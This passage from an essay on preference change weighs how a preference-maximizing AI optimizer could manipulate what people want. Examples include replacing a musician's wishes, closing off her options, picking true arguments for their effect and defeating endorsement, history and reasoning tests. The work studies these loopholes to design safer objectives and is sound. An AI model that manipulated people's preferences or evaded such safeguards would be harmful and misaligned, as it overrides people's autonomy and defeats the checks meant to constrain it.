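Harsanyi wrote about the welfare economics of variable tastes in the early 1950s. In 1955 he described a way to compare people with different tastes, which also works for comparing one person before and after their tastes change. The evaluator imagines being in each person's position with that person's tastes, and asks which she would prefer. For the health plans, she would compare having the basic plan and being used to it with having the full plan and being used to that. Harsanyi thought that evaluators who knew enough about what causes people's tastes would agree.

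The key assumption is that everyone shares one set of preferences, which ranks whole packages of circumstances and tastes. If that is true, the ranking problem disappears. But von Weizsäcker objects that later theories of this kind, which rely on preferences over preferences, simply assume fixed preferences again at a higher level. An optimizer able to change someone's taste in health plans might also be able to change her ranking of the packages.

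Von Weizsäcker assumes that whenever people prefer a new situation before they move to it, they still prefer it once they are used to it. For example, someone living in Berlin who would prefer to live in Paris should still prefer Paris after she moves and gets used to it, probably more strongly. He calls such preferences adaptive, a word that other writers usually reserve for wants shaped by narrow options. His other name for the pattern, preference conservatism, is clearer. The first table fits the assumption, but the second doesn't, because staff who wanted the full plan turn against it once they have it.

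He then considers a series of changes, each of which people approve by the tastes they have just before it. He proves that, under some further conditions, such a series never returns to its starting point if tastes are conservative. His short version of the proof adds the assumption that people get the most out of any situation when they are used to it. Write *U*(*x*; *t*) for how well situation *x* serves tastes *t*, and let *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the tastes that situations *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ produce. Then

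*U*(*x*₀; *t*₀) < *U*(*x*₁; *t*₀) ≤ *U*(*x*₁; *t*₁) < *U*(*x*₂; *t*₁) ≤ *U*(*x*₂; *t*₂)

The strict inequalities hold because people approve each step, and the others hold because they then get used to the result. The value rises with every step, so the series can't come back to *x*₀. This version of the proof compares numbers across columns, which was not valid in the tables. The full proof avoids this, but it assumes that tastes are continuous, that more of every good is better, and that different tastes are related in a fairly regular way.

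The employer might be able to use this result to rank the plans in the first table. Staff on the basic plan would reject a jump to the full plan, but they might approve slightly more cover this year, get used to it, and approve slightly more next year. If a series of approved steps leads from the basic plan to the full one and none leads back, von Weizsäcker would call the full plan better. He needs one more assumption, the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even if they know their tastes will change on the way.

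He considers the axiom weak, and for health cover it probably is, but it is much less plausible for someone with ideals. The young Russian nobleman might welcome each of a series of promotions but refuse the first if he foresaw that the last would leave him a contented landlord.

Von Weizsäcker also gives an example with three options in which the result fails. Each option produces tastes that rank the three as follows.

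| Tastes produced by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These tastes are conservative in his sense, yet people would approve a move from A to B, then to C, then back to A. His theorem excludes such cases by assuming goods that people can have a little more or less of. In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) notes that the result does not simply carry over to goods that come only in whole units. This seriously limits the theorem, because many policies can't be introduced a little at a time. His evidence for conservative tastes comes from consumer habits, such as people buying more of what they bought before, so we can infer little from it about an optimizer that can alter tastes directly and need not follow any natural pattern.

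A more recent theory lets people choose some of their own tastes. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new outlook knows that it would lead her to act differently, and she judges the resulting action by both outlooks. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the value of the change as

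(1 − λ) × value by the new outlook + λ × value by the current outlook

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is a trait of the person. Someone with a low λ has "mindset flexibility" and readily adopts an outlook that would make her satisfied with the actions it leads her to take. In the model with two possible actions, people move to one of two extreme outlooks, depending on where they start.

The formula resembles Pettigrew's weighted average, but its main purpose is to explain how people behave. It assumes each person can put both outlooks on a common scale and weigh them. An evaluator could take λ from the people affected, which would at least reflect their own trade-off between old and new wants. But this would protect the most flexible people least, and an optimizer could make someone more flexible first in order to change her outlook.

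### Caring about what one wants

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argues that no such measure can do everything people hoped preference satisfaction would do. He wants a public standard of welfare that each person can recognize as reflecting her own priorities and that doesn't favour one view of the good life over another. Preference satisfaction seems ideal for this, but people also care about which preferences they have. A committed artist wants to succeed as an artist and to go on caring about art. Friends and partners also try to maintain their affection for each other. Rawls's bare persons, who would drop any attachment for more satisfaction, could hardly have such commitments.

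Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which compare situations while the person's preferences stay the same, from extended preferences, which also compare situations in which the person has different preferences. Harsanyi's method works when only limited preferences change. For example, if someone cares only about pleasure and her taste shifts from fish to steak, her extended preferences still favour whichever dinner she will enjoy more.

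It fails when extended preferences change too. Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and come to want a banker's life. Under each set of preferences, the worst possibility scores 0 and the best scores 1. The artist rates his present life 0.8, which means he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He rates becoming a contented banker 0.3, but the banker he would become would rate that life 1.

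If the evaluator judges each life by the preferences that go with it, banking scores higher, 1 to 0.8, and the artist's wish to stay an artist doesn't matter. If she judges by the artist's preferences, she must keep using them after he has become a banker, and must count turning him back into an artist as a benefit even though he would hate it. The formula for chosen outlooks rates banking at 1 − 0.7λ, so it ranks banking higher when λ is below 2/7, but the choice of λ only determines how much of each problem she accepts. Voorhoeve makes a similar objection to averaging over time. Averaging would imply that a man who spent 30 years as an artist and 10 as a banker benefits from evening classes in art appreciation that he now considers worthless.

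Voorhoeve assumes that the artist changes through ordinary contact with friends or the passage of time, not through manipulation or oppression, so a rule against tampering would not solve the problem he raises. He suggests measuring welfare with a list of things that people with different values can all recognize as important, such as health, leisure, family life, success in one's main projects, and the conditions for developing the values one wants to have. The usual objection is that such a list doesn't fully respect each person's own view of her good, but he replies that no measure of preference satisfaction does either.

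This is a good reply to someone who prefers preference satisfaction because it is neutral. The list also helps a designer, because changing what people want does not improve their health. But an optimizer could still raise the score for success in people's main projects by giving them easier projects, and the designer would again have to defend a list.

### Better off as judged by themselves

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a similar test for nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The test is easy to apply when someone already has a clear aim, as when a forgetful heart patient is glad of text messages reminding him to take his medicine. It is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines a patient who can't decide whether to have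 a risky operation. He has the operation if the doctor emphasizes what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor emphasizes what he could lose by having it. Sunstein expects him to think himself better off in either case.

The economist Robert Sugden objects that, on this reading, any nudge that changes the patient's decision makes him better off as judged by himself. Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't determine which of the two outcomes to choose, though it does exclude outcomes that people dislike afterwards. To choose between the rest, he would investigate welfare directly or see what informed people pick when they choose actively. The employer could do the latter by giving staff the facts about both plans and removing the default.

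Some choices leave no suitable group to consult. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, though a humane one that drinks only the blood of farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it is wonderful. They know what it is like and you don't, but the change may also have altered what they find wonderful. A transformative experience teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their central preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example.

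In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no single answer for such experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that looking directly at welfare might settle the matter, although the two lives may be hard to compare on one scale. Looking directly at welfare requires an account of it that doesn't come from the people's own verdicts. Like Mara's contentment after REPLACE, the vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the change was good for them.

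### Requiring approval before and after

In the 1980s, the political theorist Jon Elster asked whether industrialization was good for people if it also changed what they wanted. Suppose villagers rate village life 6 and industrial life 8. Industrialization makes them more demanding, and they now rate village life 2 and industrial life 4. Their satisfaction has fallen from 6 to 4. An optimizer that maximized these scores would keep everyone in the village, even though people prefer industrial life both before and after the change.

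This suggests accepting a policy only if people prefer it to the alternative both by their old preferences and by the new ones it produces. This rule uses no comparisons across columns. In this example, it accepts industrialization. It also stops the employer in the second table from switching plans every year, because the switch always fails by the staff's new tastes. And it blocks Arneson's pill for anyone who now prefers a life of family and philosophy. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a related standard for people whose choices are inconsistent, which ranks one option above another roughly when they never choose the second while the first is available.

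A drawback of the rule is that it often blocks change. In the first table, neither plan counts as an improvement on the other under the rule, so the staff keep whichever they already have. Sunstein describes a driver who likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings make him stop, and who then can't imagine why anyone would do it. His old preferences opposed the change, so the rule blocks the warnings. It also blocks the work of people von Weizsäcker calls preference entrepreneurs, who introduce products that most people would have voted against but later come to value.

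The rule also protects less against manipulation than it appears to. Sunstein's undecided patient has no earlier preference, so the rule can test the doctor's influence only against the preference it creates. Where people do have earlier preferences, an optimizer can get around them by moving in steps. In von Weizsäcker's table of three options, the person favors each move by her tastes both before and after it, so the rule permits the whole cycle. It also lets someone at A, who ranks C last, reach C by way of B. Requiring the end point to be better than the starting point by her original preferences would prevent this, but it would also permanently rule out any change that those preferences rank as worse.

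An optimizer can also pass the rule by combining a change of desire with a small favour. Suppose that without the optimizer Mara would get no career and would go on wanting to perform, which scores −100. REPLACE alone fails the rule because it changes only what she wants. With or without it, the facts of her life score −100 by her wish to perform and 100 by her new wish. Now suppose the optimizer also arranges a few small concerts in the first year, which raise her satisfaction that year from −1 to −0.9. The ten years then score −99 by her wish to perform. The optimizer designs her new wish to include having played those concerts, so they count as an improvement by her new preferences too. This version of REPLACE passes the rule and scores 81 on the original count, against 70 for HELP.

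If Mara also wishes, with strength 4, to follow her own choices without anyone steering her, the trick fails. Neglect would satisfy that wish and score −60, while REPLACE with the concerts would frustrate it and score −139. This supports Voorhoeve's point that an evaluator can't leave out what people want to want. But the optimizer might first weaken Mara's wish not to be steered, through steps she approved.

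The designer could compare each policy with the best alternative for Mara rather than with neglect. Judged by her wish to perform, REPLACE then scores lower than HELP, even with the concerts. But the rule doesn't settle whether HELP or FREEZE is better, because FREEZE scores 60 to HELP's 30 by her wish to perform, while HELP scores 40 to FREEZE's 0 by her later wish to teach. People who have never had much are still more exposed, because a small favour may satisfy both their old wants and their new ones when neither includes anything better.

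## Discounting preferences adapted to poor options

An optimizer can easily satisfy people with adaptive preferences, who have learned to want little because they had few good options. A designer who gives these preferences less weight has to specify how to identify them and whether the problem with them is how they formed.

### The fox and the grapes

The standard account of adaptive preferences comes from Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, declares that they are sour, and no longer wants them. The fox is mistaken about the grapes, but the philosopher Richard Holton points out in a preface to the book that the fox could have stopped wanting them without making any mistake. The fox's preference is adaptive because it results from his belief that the grapes are out of reach.

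Holton describes two objections that Elster draws from such cases against the utilitarian theory that it is right to satisfy people's desires. The first is that if desires adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the theory would give no guidance. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. The title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), adds that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from grapes he thinks are sour, even though he thinks so only because he expects to go without them.

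Elster has no such objection to character planning, in which someone who knows that an option is unavailable deliberately cultivates desires she can satisfy, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Adaptation, by contrast, happens without the person noticing.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that this contrast is incomplete, because hunger and tiredness also produce desires that nobody consciously plans, and nobody worries about those. Elster suggests elsewhere that drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order preferences guide character planning. Colburn replies with an example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife would rather not wash the dishes but also wants to have only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. A higher-order preference has shaped what she wants, yet this hardly looks like planning. Colburn proposes that adaptation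 instead involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. Presumably the fox could not keep despising the grapes if he saw that he did so only because they hung too high.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead distinguishes the two by their results, arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The fox has come to dislike the grapes he can't reach, but he hasn't changed his mind about what makes grapes worth eating.

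### Satisfaction as a measure of deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptation to argue against measuring deprivation by how satisfied people are. Sen worried that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they can get, so a survey of their satisfaction would make their deprivation look slight. He proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster described only one form of adaptation. Sen and Nussbaum also had in mind people who never wanted more because they never saw anyone like them have it.

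Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 survey of an area near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about one in forty widows, who were among the most deprived people there. Newer work has found similar patterns. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor usually fare worse on life expectancy and mortality. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, found that the region where older women live generally affects how they perceive their health.

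This evidence shows that people's reports can mislead, but it is weaker evidence about what they want. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the reports greatly understated both. But hypertension often has no symptoms, so many of those who had it probably didn't know. Someone who doesn't know she is ill may want to be healthy as much as anyone else. If satisfaction depends on the facts, her preference already counts as unsatisfied, so the designer doesn't need to apply a discount. *In general, how do you feel today?* also describes a defence of self-reports, which is that people's perceptions of their health largely determine when they seek care.

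Nussbaum's interviews offer a closer example of adapted desires. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, carried heavy loads for less pay than the men and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, and seemed to regard this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that a just society should secure certain central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people have learned to want them.

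The philosopher Harriet Baber doubts that such cases show adapted preferences. Jayamma may have wanted equal pay but thought it useless to ask. If so, an objective that counts what she wants rather than what she puts up with would already favour paying her more.

### What an optimizer gains

Persuading or drugging someone to change a desire takes effort, but closing off an option may take almost none, and the person then changes the desire herself. An optimizer could carry out REPLACE this way by making sure that no conservatory or concert hall accepts Mara, without directly altering her wishes. After a miserable year, she decides that she never really liked performing and comes to want only her job in a music shop. This policy scores 80, against 70 for HELP.

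If she only stopped wanting to perform and formed no new wish, the total would be −10. A higher total therefore requires that she also come to value the options she still has. The total would be higher still if her preferences were shaped early. If Mara had grown up without ever hearing a piano and had always wanted the job in the shop, she would have had no miserable year, and the ten years would score 100.

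The first of Elster's objections is more serious for an optimizer than for a philosopher. If people eventually adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them about equally, and the optimizer would choose the one that left it the most resources for other things, usually the one that gave people least. Real people don't adapt to everything, and some want a thing more because they can't have it, which Elster calls a counteradaptive preference. But these differences only give the optimizer a reason to find out who gives up easily and close off their options first.

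Neither Colburn's test nor Bovens's would reliably prevent this. The optimizer could tell Mara that it has closed the concert halls to her and offer to teach her to be content. If she then talked herself into loving the shop and revised her reasons to match, she would know why she wanted what she wanted, and her preferences would be coherent.

A discount works better at first. If adapted desires get a weight *d* between 0 and 1, REPLACE scores −10 + 90*d*, which is less than HELP's 70 whenever *d* is below 8/9. Leaving CREATE aside, even a mild discount therefore puts HELP back in first place.

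This assumes that Mara's wish to teach counts in full. Under HELP, her concert career satisfied her wish to perform only at 0.6, and she may have turned to teaching because she saw that performing would never go better. If so, her options shaped what she came to want, even though nobody steered her. The table shows the results if adapted desires get half weight.

| Policy | No discount | Wish to teach not adapted | Wish to teach adapted |
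|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| REPLACE | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| FREEZE | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If her wish to teach is adapted, the discount makes FREEZE the best policy. HELP then scores 30 + 40*d* and comes first only if *d* is between 0.75 and 0.8. Which desires are discounted affects the result more than the size of the discount does.

### The prisoner and the athlete

A man serving a life sentence and a sprinter whose knees have given out might each be wretched for a year and then, without noticing, come to want something other than what they lost. The prisoner now wants his cell, his routine and his radio, the sprinter wants to coach, and both are content. Most people would be glad for the sprinter and would think something had gone badly wrong for the prisoner. An optimizer that discounted both men's new desires would treat the sprinter's coaching career as second-rate, while one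 that counted them in full would have no reason to release the prisoner.

Donald Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. In his view, a preference ordinarily gives a person some reason to act on it, and forming it in response to what was feasible doesn't by itself remove that reason. His test for whether a preference is worth pursuing is whether the person endorses it on reflection. This test works well for the athlete, but the prisoner may endorse his routine just as sincerely after thirty years. Bruckner grants that his notion of reflection needs refining, because people can endorse irrational preferences on reflection, yet requiring them to be fully informed would be too demanding.

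Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the standard examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Two cases strongly support this argument. The first is a man who has not adapted to anything, but has always wanted to live in a small locked room and would choose it over anything else. Anyone who gives little weight to the prisoner's contentment will probably give little weight to this man's too. The second is the athlete, who has adapted, though nothing seems wrong.

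The designer might look for another difference between the two men that doesn't require her to say which lives are good. She could ask whether each man would return to his old life if he could. But the athlete might accept new knees tomorrow, while the prisoner may be terrified of release, so this test would discount the wrong man's desires. Or she could ask whether other people took away the man's options, as they did to the prisoner but not the athlete. But a castaway who has come to want only his island still seems badly off, though nobody put him there, and a sprinter who took up coaching after an unjust ban still seems to be doing well.

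It looks more promising to ask what other options each man had. The athlete chose coaching when he could have gone into business or back to university, while the prisoner had nothing else to choose. This test requires no opinion about coaching, but it requires counting options, and the prisoner has thousands if every way of arranging his day counts as one. The designer can dismiss these as trivial only by judging which differences between options matter. If she leaves that judgment to the prisoner, she is relying on his adapted preferences again.

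Someone who wants to avoid a list of goods can reasonably reply that the story probably leaves out some of the prisoner's desires. A real prisoner almost certainly still wants company, or some say over when he eats, and these unmet desires already lower his total. Readers may keep imagining such desires even when told that he has none. A man who lacked them would be so unusual that people's intuitions about him may be unreliable.

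A defender of Nussbaum's list can reply that an optimizer would try to produce exactly this unusual man. She can also reply that the two cases differ because the athlete still has friends, work and freedom of movement, while the prisoner has almost none of these. The first reply may be enough for a prison inspector, who deals with men whose other desires have survived. The second is stronger for the designer of a powerful optimizer, though it openly relies on a view about which lives are good, an objection that other repairs also face.

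### Whose wants lose weight

A discount can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a villager wants a well near her house with strength 10 and has never thought of asking for piped water. A rich man wants a second car with strength 4. The optimizer can provide only one, and either would move a wish from −1 (frustrated) to 1 (satisfied). At full weight, the well adds 20 and the car adds 8. If the villager's wish counts as adapted and gets a weight of 0.3, the well adds only 6, and the optimizer buys the car. Discounting only her satisfaction and not her frustration would help, since the well would then add 10 + 3 = 13. But her wish would still count for less than the same wish in someone with a more fortunate past.

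The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns development workers against a similar mistake. A woman who gives most of the food to her husband and sons may know that she is underfed, and may be protecting her place in a household she depends on. Overriding what she says she wants could take away that protection. Khader would question a preference only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. She wants outsiders to work this out with the people concerned. Her account also suggests a practical way to test a preference, by widening someone's options and seeing whether she still wants the same thing. An optimizer that maximizes satisfaction has little incentive to run that test, because a contented person who discovers something better may become harder to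 please.

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they don't want to be cured. Other people often dismiss this as sour grapes, but Elizabeth Barnes objects that they are assuming disability is bad, which is what's in dispute. Sexism narrows women's options too, but nobody concludes that a woman who is glad to be a woman has an adaptive preference. Disabled people's desires may still adapt to poor options. For example, someone may have stopped wanting to go out because her building has no lift. The designer can have a lift put in and see what she wants afterwards, without discounting her contentment with her body.

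Rosa Terlazzo argues that when an experience has transformed someone and left them with adaptive preferences, satisfying those preferences can be better for them than the alternatives. She also argues that they might have been better off with a different experience that did not make their preferences adapt. In her view, both claims hold on the most widely defended accounts of well-being. For example, a prisoner released after thirty years may well be better off in a quiet room with a fixed routine, though it would have been better for him not to become someone who needs that.

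A designer could build this difference in timing into the objective with a narrower preference-affecting rule that denies the optimizer advance credit only for desires it produces by closing off options. The villager's wish for a well would then count as much as an equally strong wish of the rich man's. REPLACE would fall to −10, and HELP would keep its 70 because the optimizer closed off nothing. Nobody would have to decide whether working in a music shop is a good life. But the rule covers only options that the optimizer itself takes away, so in a village where no girl had ever thought of going to school, the optimizer could satisfy everyone without building a school.

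## Requiring that preferences be formed without manipulation

A rule about closed options would not stop an optimizer that left every concert hall open to Mara and changed her mind some other way. The designer could count only the preferences that people formed freely. This would exclude the wish that REPLACE gives Mara and keep her unprompted wish to teach. But people learn most of their wants from others, as Hayek pointed out, so the designer needs a test of whether a preference is still the person's own after others have influenced it.

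Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomous people live by motives that are in some sense their own and not the product of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about how to identify those motives.

### Three tests of a free preference

Suppose the optimizer secretly plays recordings to Mara while she sleeps. After a year, she no longer wants to perform and wants only to keep a job in a music shop. The designer could check this new wish by endorsement, by history or by reasoning.

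The endorsement test comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of higher-order preferences. The designer asks Mara whether she wants to have the new wish and to act on it. An addict who hates his craving fails this test, but one who doesn't object to it passes, at least on the strict version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), which ignores where his attitudes came from.

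John Christman proposed a history test in 1991. Alfred Mele quotes its main condition in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), which is that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Christman also required that nothing prevented her from reflecting, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. To apply the test, the designer tells Mara about the recordings and finds out whether she objects.

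Mele looks at whether the influence bypassed the person's control over her own mind. He imagines Ann, a philosopher who became devoted to her work through years of effort, and Beth, an easygoing colleague. Their dean has brainwashers instill Ann's values in Beth overnight. The two women now think alike, so a test of their present attitudes alone can't distinguish them, but Beth's values seem not to be her own. A designer who follows Mele traces what caused Mara's wish and checks whether that cause worked through her capacity to weigh reasons.

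All three tests reject the recordings, but the optimizer can adapt to each of them.

| Test | Why the recordings fail | How the optimizer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Mara still wants to be someone who lives for performing | Change that higher-order preference first |
| History | She objects when she hears about them | Make her approve of guidance during sleep |
| Reasoning | They worked while she was asleep | Use true arguments, chosen for their effect |

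Zinke describes how an optimizer could get around the endorsement test. If a higher-order preference protects a lower one, the optimizer changes the highest-order relevant preference first and works down, so that no remaining preference conflicts with the next change. If the hierarchy has no top, it changes every relevant preference at once. It could also delete Mara's higher-order preferences altogether, which would make her what Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that has no such preferences and so does not object to any of its desires.

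Critics raised a similar problem about ordinary oppression, which can distort a person's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves. Checking those judgments against still higher-order ones starts an infinite regress. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, responds by requiring authentic values, meaning values with no coercion or manipulation in their history. This ends the regress, but a designer can't use the test to find out what manipulation is, because she needs a definition of manipulation to apply it.

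The history test depends heavily on when Mara gives her verdict. If she gives it afterwards, the optimizer can instil approval of the process along with the wish. She may then reflect calmly and rationally, as Christman requires, but from values that the optimizer supplied. If the test uses the verdict she would have given before the change, the recordings fail the test, but so do many changes for the better. For example, a boy brought up to despise his neighbours might have resisted if he had noticed that playing with their children was wearing away his contempt.

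### When the persuader is much better

The reasoning test seems harder to cheat, since the optimizer has to give Mara reasons and let her think about them. But it could do that by telling her true, relevant stories every evening about pianists who injured their hands, earned almost nothing or spent their lives in hotel rooms. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, notes that true statements can manipulate people, as true reports of plane crashes might frighten someone out of flying.

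A friend could try the same thing, but he would have only a few stories and would be guessing which ones would move her. The optimizer can search a large number of true arguments for the ones that would. Suppose the effects of true arguments on Mara follow a bell curve centred on no effect. The strongest of ten arguments will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the centre, and the strongest of a million about 4.9. If the optimizer can also predict what Mara will conclude from each selection of arguments, it determines her conclusion by choosing what to tell her, even if she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

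The reasoning test relies on conditions that usually hold between people of similar ability. The listener can find someone about as skilled to argue the other side, and she knows roughly what a sales pitch sounds like. If an argument still convinces her under these conditions, that is some evidence that it is good. When the persuader is far more skilled, she may never hear an equally skilled reply or notice that she needs one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that legal tests based on whether a message would mislead a reasonable person also fail here, because a system can aim its message at one person. How close present systems come to such persuasion has to be measured.

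The designer could require the optimizer to present both sides, but someone must then decide which considerations are relevant and how much attention each deserves. A numerical limit on how far the optimizer may shift anyone's preferences would avoid that judgment, though it would restrict good advice as much as bad.

Some philosophers would call people autonomous only if nobody else constrained them while they were forming their desires. This view could exclude someone who freely chose a life of following orders, in a convent or an army. Critics object that it then favours some ways of life over others, which the preference objective was meant to avoid. Other philosophers hold the stricter view that any cause outside a person's control undermines her autonomy, which would leave a designer with hardly any preferences to count.

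### What manipulation by an AI system is

A designer could look at what the system did instead of testing the preference. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes possible definitions of manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its score, as REPLACE does. It has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how influencing that person affects some objective. A simple recommender might have the incentive without the intent if it changes people without planning to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could also infer intent from the aims of the designers or the product, or ask what effects were foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases.

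Covertness is the extent to which the person is unaware of how the system is influencing her. Some researchers make it part of the definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that people can manipulate one another openly, as with a guilt trip. Similarly, a powerful optimizer might tell Mara exactly what it was doing and still manipulate her, so openness is not enough to make influence acceptable. Some influence is welcome, however, as when a smoker asks an app to change what he craves.

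Harm is the hardest element for a preference utilitarian to use. If harming Mara means lowering the total satisfaction of the preferences she has at the time, REPLACE does not harm her, because it raises that total. The designer can say that REPLACE harms her only by using her earlier preferences or some other account of what is good for her. The designer could leave harm out and rely on incentive and intent, but both can also be present in good teaching, since a good teacher may gain from changing what a pupil wants and plan to do it.

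### Legitimate changes of value

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of forum posts, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. REPLACE causes an illegitimate change in Mara's values, and FREEZE prevents a legitimate one. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. She imagines Daniel, who suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it.

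Ammann suggests that the difference is how far a person directs the change herself and can still slow, stop or redirect it. She offers this criterion only as a starting point. She imagines Finley, whose recommender shows jazz videos until Finley is obsessed, and finds this case unclear.

A designer can implement this criterion, since a system can tell people what it is doing and let them stop it. But some good changes, such as having a child, can't be stopped halfway. An optimizer could also make sure Mara will never want to stop the process, then give her a button that stops it.

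A person's ratings alone cannot show whether a change in their preferences was legitimate. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 beforehand, but at 100 once he believes them, so a system that adds up his ratings as they come in will convert him if it has enough time. They point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For instance, Bob might dread physiotherapy until it starts to work. A designer who wants the system to distinguish the two cases has to give it information about how Bob's preferences changed, as well as his ratings.

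She also has to say what makes a process acceptable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises this difficulty about Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, because people must then agree on what a fair process is. They may still find that easier than agreeing on which values are best.

### Recommenders and the desires people endorse

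In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that existing recommender systems already pull people away from the desires they endorse. These systems rank items largely by the likes, comments, shares and viewing time they predict, mostly from past behaviour. Viewing time, like a click, is poor evidence of what a user wants to want. She may spend twelve seconds on a video even though she thinks that kind of video wastes her time, or only because her spouse is talking to her.

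Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Though they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and still had them in the last weeks of the study. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

The argument makes a convincing case that recommenders don't know what people endorse, but a weaker case that they consistently steer people away from it. Ignorance alone would produce errors in both directions. Recommenders would consistently steer people away from what they endorse only if behaviour on these platforms leaned towards impulses people would rather not have. The phone experiment supports that for time spent, but it did not compare feeds with and without a recommender, and participants kept most of their screen time. Brown also acknowledges that platforms rank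 content lower when they classify it as clickbait or low-quality news.

Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, provided people know why they were shown them. In his example, a progressive Muslim called Farah keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and decides to see less of her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. Farah endorses her decision, so it passes Frankfurt's test, though she might well abandon it if she learned why she saw the posts.

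Brown proposes that platforms explain their recommendations and ask users what they want to see. That should help with today's systems, which mostly track behaviour. But a more capable optimizer scored on what people say they want to want would score higher by changing what they say.

### A filter or a constraint

A designer can protect autonomy with a filter, a constraint, or both. The filter excludes preferences produced by manipulation from the sum. The constraint forbids the optimizer from manipulating anyone, even if doing so would increase the total.

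The filter takes away the reward for satisfying a manipulated preference, so REPLACE again falls to −10. But manipulation can raise the total in other ways. If no career is within Mara's reach, leaving her alone scores −100, and removing her wish still raises the score to −10. Suppose the honeymoon couple's wishes each have strength 10. A trip to the sea satisfies him and frustrates her, for a total of 0. If the optimizer first manipulates her into wanting the sea, the filter ignores her new wish, but his still adds 10. The designer could keep counting the wish she lost, but would then need to know how long she would have kept it.

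A filter also discounts the preferences of people who have been manipulated. Elsa may now love jazz more than anything else, but under a strict filter the optimizer would have no reason to let her hear any.

A constraint blocks manipulation even when manipulation would raise the total, and it still counts Elsa's love of jazz. It rules out REPLACE, and if the designer also excludes beings that the optimizer creates, HELP comes first at 70. But the constraint has to limit the optimizer's own actions rather than impose a large penalty for each act of manipulation in the world. With a penalty, the optimizer would manipulate one person if that stopped someone else from manipulating five. The limit also has a drawback, since an optimizer that respects it may do nothing while others manipulate people, and may even benefit from the results.

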